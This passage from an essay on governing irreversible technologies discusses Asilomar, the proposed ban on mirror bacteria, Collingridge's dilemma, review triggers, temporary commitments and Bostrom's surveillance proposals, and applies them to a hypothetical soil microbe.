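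The agency began to relax those rules within a few years, partly because its researchers had tested the danger on a small scale. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice that received the virus itself.

The precautions delayed some research and made laboratories pay for secure rooms. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause a mistake. The delay does not seem to have held up medicine for long, since a company had made human insulin in bacteria by 1978. More seriously, the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was secretly using the new methods to develop them.

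This research has caused no known epidemic, but that is weak evidence that the rules prevented one, because later results suggested that most of the experiments were safe anyway. It is easier to show that scientists kept to a voluntary pause and that officials loosened the rules when the evidence changed. That is a considerable success for a first plan made with little knowledge of the risks.

### The warning against mirror life

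Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once.

Some biologists used to think mirror life would be safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that Ed Regis and George Church proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a self-contained system that would not interact with other life. In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that a similar lack of interaction could make it dangerous. A mirror bacterium might escape the viruses, predators and immune defences that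 keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could then spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in many plants and animals, including humans.

Their evidence was indirect, because nobody could test a whole mirror bacterium without making one. Experiments had shown that the immune system has trouble cutting up mirror proteins, which it must do to recognise an invader, and that these proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror version could probably feed itself outside a laboratory. An immunologist told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs that might help. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* noted that the words "may" and "possible" occur hundreds of times in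 the accompanying technical report.

The scientists at Asilomar relied on containment, but Adamala and colleagues thought it would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Laboratories have accidents, and bacteria that depend on an artificial nutrient can evolve to do without it. Even if the safeguard never failed, somebody could deliberately remove it, which would be much easier than making the first mirror bacterium. The strain of the example microbe that needs a rare chemical has the same weakness, because a rival company or an impatient farmers' cooperative could buy it and try to restore the genes it lacks.

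They therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows it would be safe, and that nobody make a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions, because these molecules last longer in the body and can be useful as drugs. They also called for regular reviews of the rules as science advances.

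Many organisations have since supported some kind of limit. Researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement, quoted by Think Global Health, that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists much of what followed. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and in February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and an American foundation jointly called for international safeguards. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommended a global forum to agree on red lines before the technology is feasible.

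The most definite action came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) stopped federal funding for a list of dangerous types of biological research, including making mirror organisms. The government acknowledges in the policy that stopping privately funded work would need further legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, there was no binding worldwide ban as of autumn 2026, and many existing restrictions did not cover private money.

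The ban on mirror organisms has so far meant giving up little. In 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $3 million to a project to build mirror cells, and some of the recipients later joined the warning and gave up that goal. Chemists can make mirror drugs without mirror bacteria. More would be lost if governments banned much earlier steps. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would forbid even mirror ribosomes, copies of the cell's protein-making machinery. These could be a cheap way to make mirror drugs, but they would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. The American policy also restricts much other research on disease, and experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) said this could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

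Success is even harder to show than it was for Asilomar. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be working to create mirror organisms, so the warning may have changed people's plans. But if nobody has made a mirror bacterium by 2045, the reason could be that scientists kept their word or that the task was too difficult. In either case, we still wouldn't know whether the bacteria would have been dangerous. Researchers can still check some of the reasoning, at little risk, by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules. A strong response would be a reason to reconsider the ban.

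Planners can also count on less time than the original estimate suggests. Adamala and colleagues estimated in 2024 that mirror life was at least a decade away. In 2026, researchers in Minnesota made an ordinary-handed synthetic cell from non-living parts that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has also warned that more powerful AI could considerably shorten the time left, according to The Straits Times.

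### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem that both groups of scientists faced. People can easily change or stop a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city can easily refuse its first motorway, for instance, but once suburbs have been built along it, closing it would cut residents off from their jobs.

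Collingridge advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Small, quickly built units usually suit this approach better than one enormous project, because people can stop building if the first few disappoint them. A flexible option may be worth choosing even if a rigid one would perform slightly better when everything goes to plan.

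His rule favours a ban on making mirror bacteria, though it is sometimes mistaken for general permission to try things and see. The evidence for the ban is incomplete, but a government can lift a ban the next year, whereas making a mirror bacterium could be impossible to correct. The example microbe is a similar case, except that banning it could also do irreversible harm, through hunger.

### Triggers for review

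A plan is easier to correct if people decide beforehand what would make them change it. They choose something to measure, set a threshold, and decide what to do if the measurement crosses it. Britain's Environment Agency uses this method in its Thames Estuary plan, which protects London from flooding. The agency monitors the sea level and the condition of the defences, reviews the plan regularly, and can bring major works forward, so the plan does not depend on a single forecast of sea level for 2100. In 2023, the agency brought the deadline for raising some riverside defences forward by 15 years, to 2050. The adaptive speed limit on new technology is the same type of plan.

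The threshold for action has to leave time to act. Suppose the area of damaged soil doubles every year, treatment takes three years to organise, and the country could tolerate damage to 8% of its farmland. The area would double three times before treatment began, so the government should start organising treatment when the damage reaches 1%.

A delay between the microbe's arrival and the damage makes this much harder. If soil doesn't decline until five years after the microbe reaches it, by the time 1% of farmland is damaged, the microbe has already spread to 32%. It would reach the rest within two years, before treatment could begin. A damage threshold would therefore be useless. Inspectors would have to look for the microbe itself, and they might still have no way to remove it.

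RAND reached a similar conclusion about mirror life in a report summarised by Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It said that adaptive governance, in which people adjust the rules as events unfold, offers little protection because there are few reliable early warnings and it may already be too late to contain mirror life after the first successful experiment. MacKenzie and colleagues cite a finding from a British government meeting that existing methods of monitoring disease could not detect mirror life. They propose a test that uses fluorescent dyes and polarised light, and say researchers could develop it using a natural left-handed form of DNA.

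Governments can also set triggers for the steps that come before a mirror bacterium. A workshop at the National Academies discussed rules for successive technical milestones. For example, a funder could require an outside review when a laboratory makes its first mirror ribosome, and stop funding the work before anyone combines one with a mirror genome. RAND is right that waiting for signs of harm would be hopeless, which is a reason to set the triggers earlier, while everything in the laboratory is still harmless.

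Triggers work only if somebody has to act on them. A company that has already spent a billion dollars on its microbe can find reasons to call a bad result an anomaly. It would help to give the decision to a regulator with no money in the project, and to publish the threshold before the first planting.

### Temporary commitments and the long reflection

Some plans deal with choices about the whole future, for which nobody could name the right threshold. MacAskill thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake". In *How to Make the Future Better*, he suggests keeping options open by preventing a small group from using advanced AI to seize power, agreeing on rules for space before anyone claims it, slowing the most rapid period of AI progress, and making important commitments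 explicitly temporary.

Temporary commitments have precedents. The countries that founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964 began with interim agreements and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973, when they knew much more about satellites. But an expiry date helps only if people are willing to let the commitment end. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

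Suppose a world authority over farming lapses every ten years unless its members renew it. If the chance of renewal is 90% each time, the authority will last a century on average. If renewal is a formality and the chance is 99%, it will last a thousand years on average, and by then it may be able to prevent a vote against it. It would be safer to give the authority few powers to begin with and to let members leave without its permission.

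A ban on doing something irreversible, however, should stay in force until people have reviewed the evidence and decided to lift it. If a ban on mirror life lapsed because a committee missed a deadline, somebody could make a mirror bacterium before the committee met again. Permission to do something irreversible should lapse unless people renew it. A licence to sell the dependent strain, for example, could sensibly expire after three years.

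The most ambitious way to keep options open is the *long reflection*, which Ord and MacAskill have both discussed. After making itself reasonably safe, humanity would spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before committing to one permanently. MacAskill treats this as one possible form of *viatopia*, a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully.

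The time lost to reflection would matter very little in a future that lasts a billion years, as in Bostrom's argument for putting safety before speed. The danger during the reflection matters far more. At a risk of only 0.01% a year, humanity would have almost a 10% chance of destroying itself over a thousand years of reflection, so the risk has to be very low before the reflection begins.

The economist Robin Hanson has objected that somebody would have to stop everyone else from acting during the reflection. If one group left for the stars while the others were still debating, it could settle much of the question by itself. Preventing that would take a powerful world government, which might decide never to end the reflection. Countries could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing to postpone only a few irreversible acts, such as claiming other star systems, while otherwise living and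 arguing as they do now.

### How planning can become the irreversible mistake

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint. Planners who change everything at once cannot tell which change caused which result, so they learn little from their mistakes. They also need a great deal of power, and because a large plan always hurts somebody, they will be tempted to silence complaints and will then no longer hear about the harm they are doing. Popper preferred piecemeal reforms, such as a new kind of health insurance, which people can judge separately and reverse.

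Popper's argument is a good reason to fear a permanent plan for civilisation, but like Wildavsky's case for trial and error, it assumes that people will survive their mistakes and learn from them. A rule against making mirror bacteria forbids a single act and leaves nearly everyone's life unchanged, so Popper could have supported it as a piecemeal reform. Gérard Escher, an adviser who spoke on the subject in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), similarly argued for clear, narrow red lines over broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger.

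Bostrom's proposals in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* are much harder to reconcile with Popper. Bostrom argued that ordinary policing would not be enough if somebody might invent a cheap technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing mass destruction. The world would also need strong global governance, so that no country could refuse to cooperate. He illustrated extreme surveillance with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" and "freedom officers" monitor what they do.

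Nielsen notes that Bostrom presents this as an extreme solution, mainly for a world where the danger is very likely and close. Nielsen finds the proposal alarming because of the record of secret police such as the Stasi, and doubts that its benefits would justify it. Liu and colleagues add that AI surveillance that could catch someone engineering a pandemic could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. Such a government might then be impossible to remove, a form of lock-in.

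People who accepted permanent surveillance to prevent the devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis might exchange a disaster they could recover from for one they could not. Suppose surveillance would remove a 10% chance of devastation, and one devastation in twenty would be permanent. Surveillance would then reduce the chance of permanent loss by 0.5 percentage points. If it also had a 1% chance of producing an equally bad and permanent tyranny, it would add twice as much risk of permanent loss as it removed.

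Bostrom fairly replies that survivors would still know how to make the weapon, so the devastation could happen repeatedly. With enough repetitions, the risk of permanent loss would be much higher than 0.5%. But this justifies surveillance only once people know that such a weapon exists, and by then there may be no time to set it up. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, and neither side has a good solution to it.

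Nielsen suggests trying to design surveillance that detects catastrophic weapons while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now. He notes that most existing systems have little outside oversight or competition, so there should be room to improve them. He has not shown how to build such a system, and the guarantee would have to hold even after the people in charge changed. Monitoring purchases of a few unusual chemicals, as Adamala and colleagues propose for mirror life, would intrude much less, but it works only against dangers that require something few people buy.

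Planning that forbids too much could also leave society unable to change. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the loss of the ability to adapt to new circumstances as a possible route to extinction. If a government banned a field of research for forty years and then repealed the ban, there might be nobody left who could teach the subject. Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, such as better monitoring of disease. This is less likely to cause stagnation. Nielsen observes that markets provide too little protection of this kind, because much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others.

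### A checklist for the microbe

One way to judge a plan is to ask the same questions about each part of it. The table below shows this for two stages of the microbe plan. The first stage is the greenhouse trial and limited sales of the dependent strain, and the second is sales of the real microbe.

| Question | Greenhouse trial and dependent strain | Real microbe |
|---|---|---|
| What could nobody undo? | Probably nothing, unless a mutation or a person removes the dependence | Its spread through the soil |
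| Which layers of defence would remain? | All three | Mainly resilience |
| Could one event weaken several layers? | Yes, a war could stop inspections and empty the grain stores | Yes, and the microbe itself could ruin the fields that refill the stores |
| What result would change the plan? | A fall in native fungi would stop it, and healthy fields would let it expand | Bad results could stop sales but not the microbe |
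| Is there time to act on that result? | Yes, if inspectors can cut off the chemical within a season | Probably not, if damage takes years to appear |
| Who bears the cost of caution or error? | Farmers who must buy the chemical or wait for the strain | Anyone who eats food grown in damaged soil |
| Can people end the plan? | Yes, the licence expires after three years | They can end the sales but not the release |

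The first stage does well, but it has two weaknesses. A thief or rival could remove the strain's dependence on the chemical, so the company should guard its samples and the regulator should test neighbouring fields for altered versions. Poor farmers may also be unable to afford the chemical. Unless someone pays for it, or for grain while they wait, they have a strong reason to plant an altered strain that works without it. Subsidising the chemical would therefore reduce this risk as well as help the farmers.

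The second stage fails on nearly every question that involves changing course. Selling the real microbe could still be justified if hunger became so severe that a small risk of permanent damage was worth taking. But success in the first stage should not lead automatically to the second. The licence for the dependent strain should require a separate decision on selling the real microbe, and should bar the regulator from considering it until somebody has found a way to remove the microbe from open soil without releasing another organism that nobody can recall.
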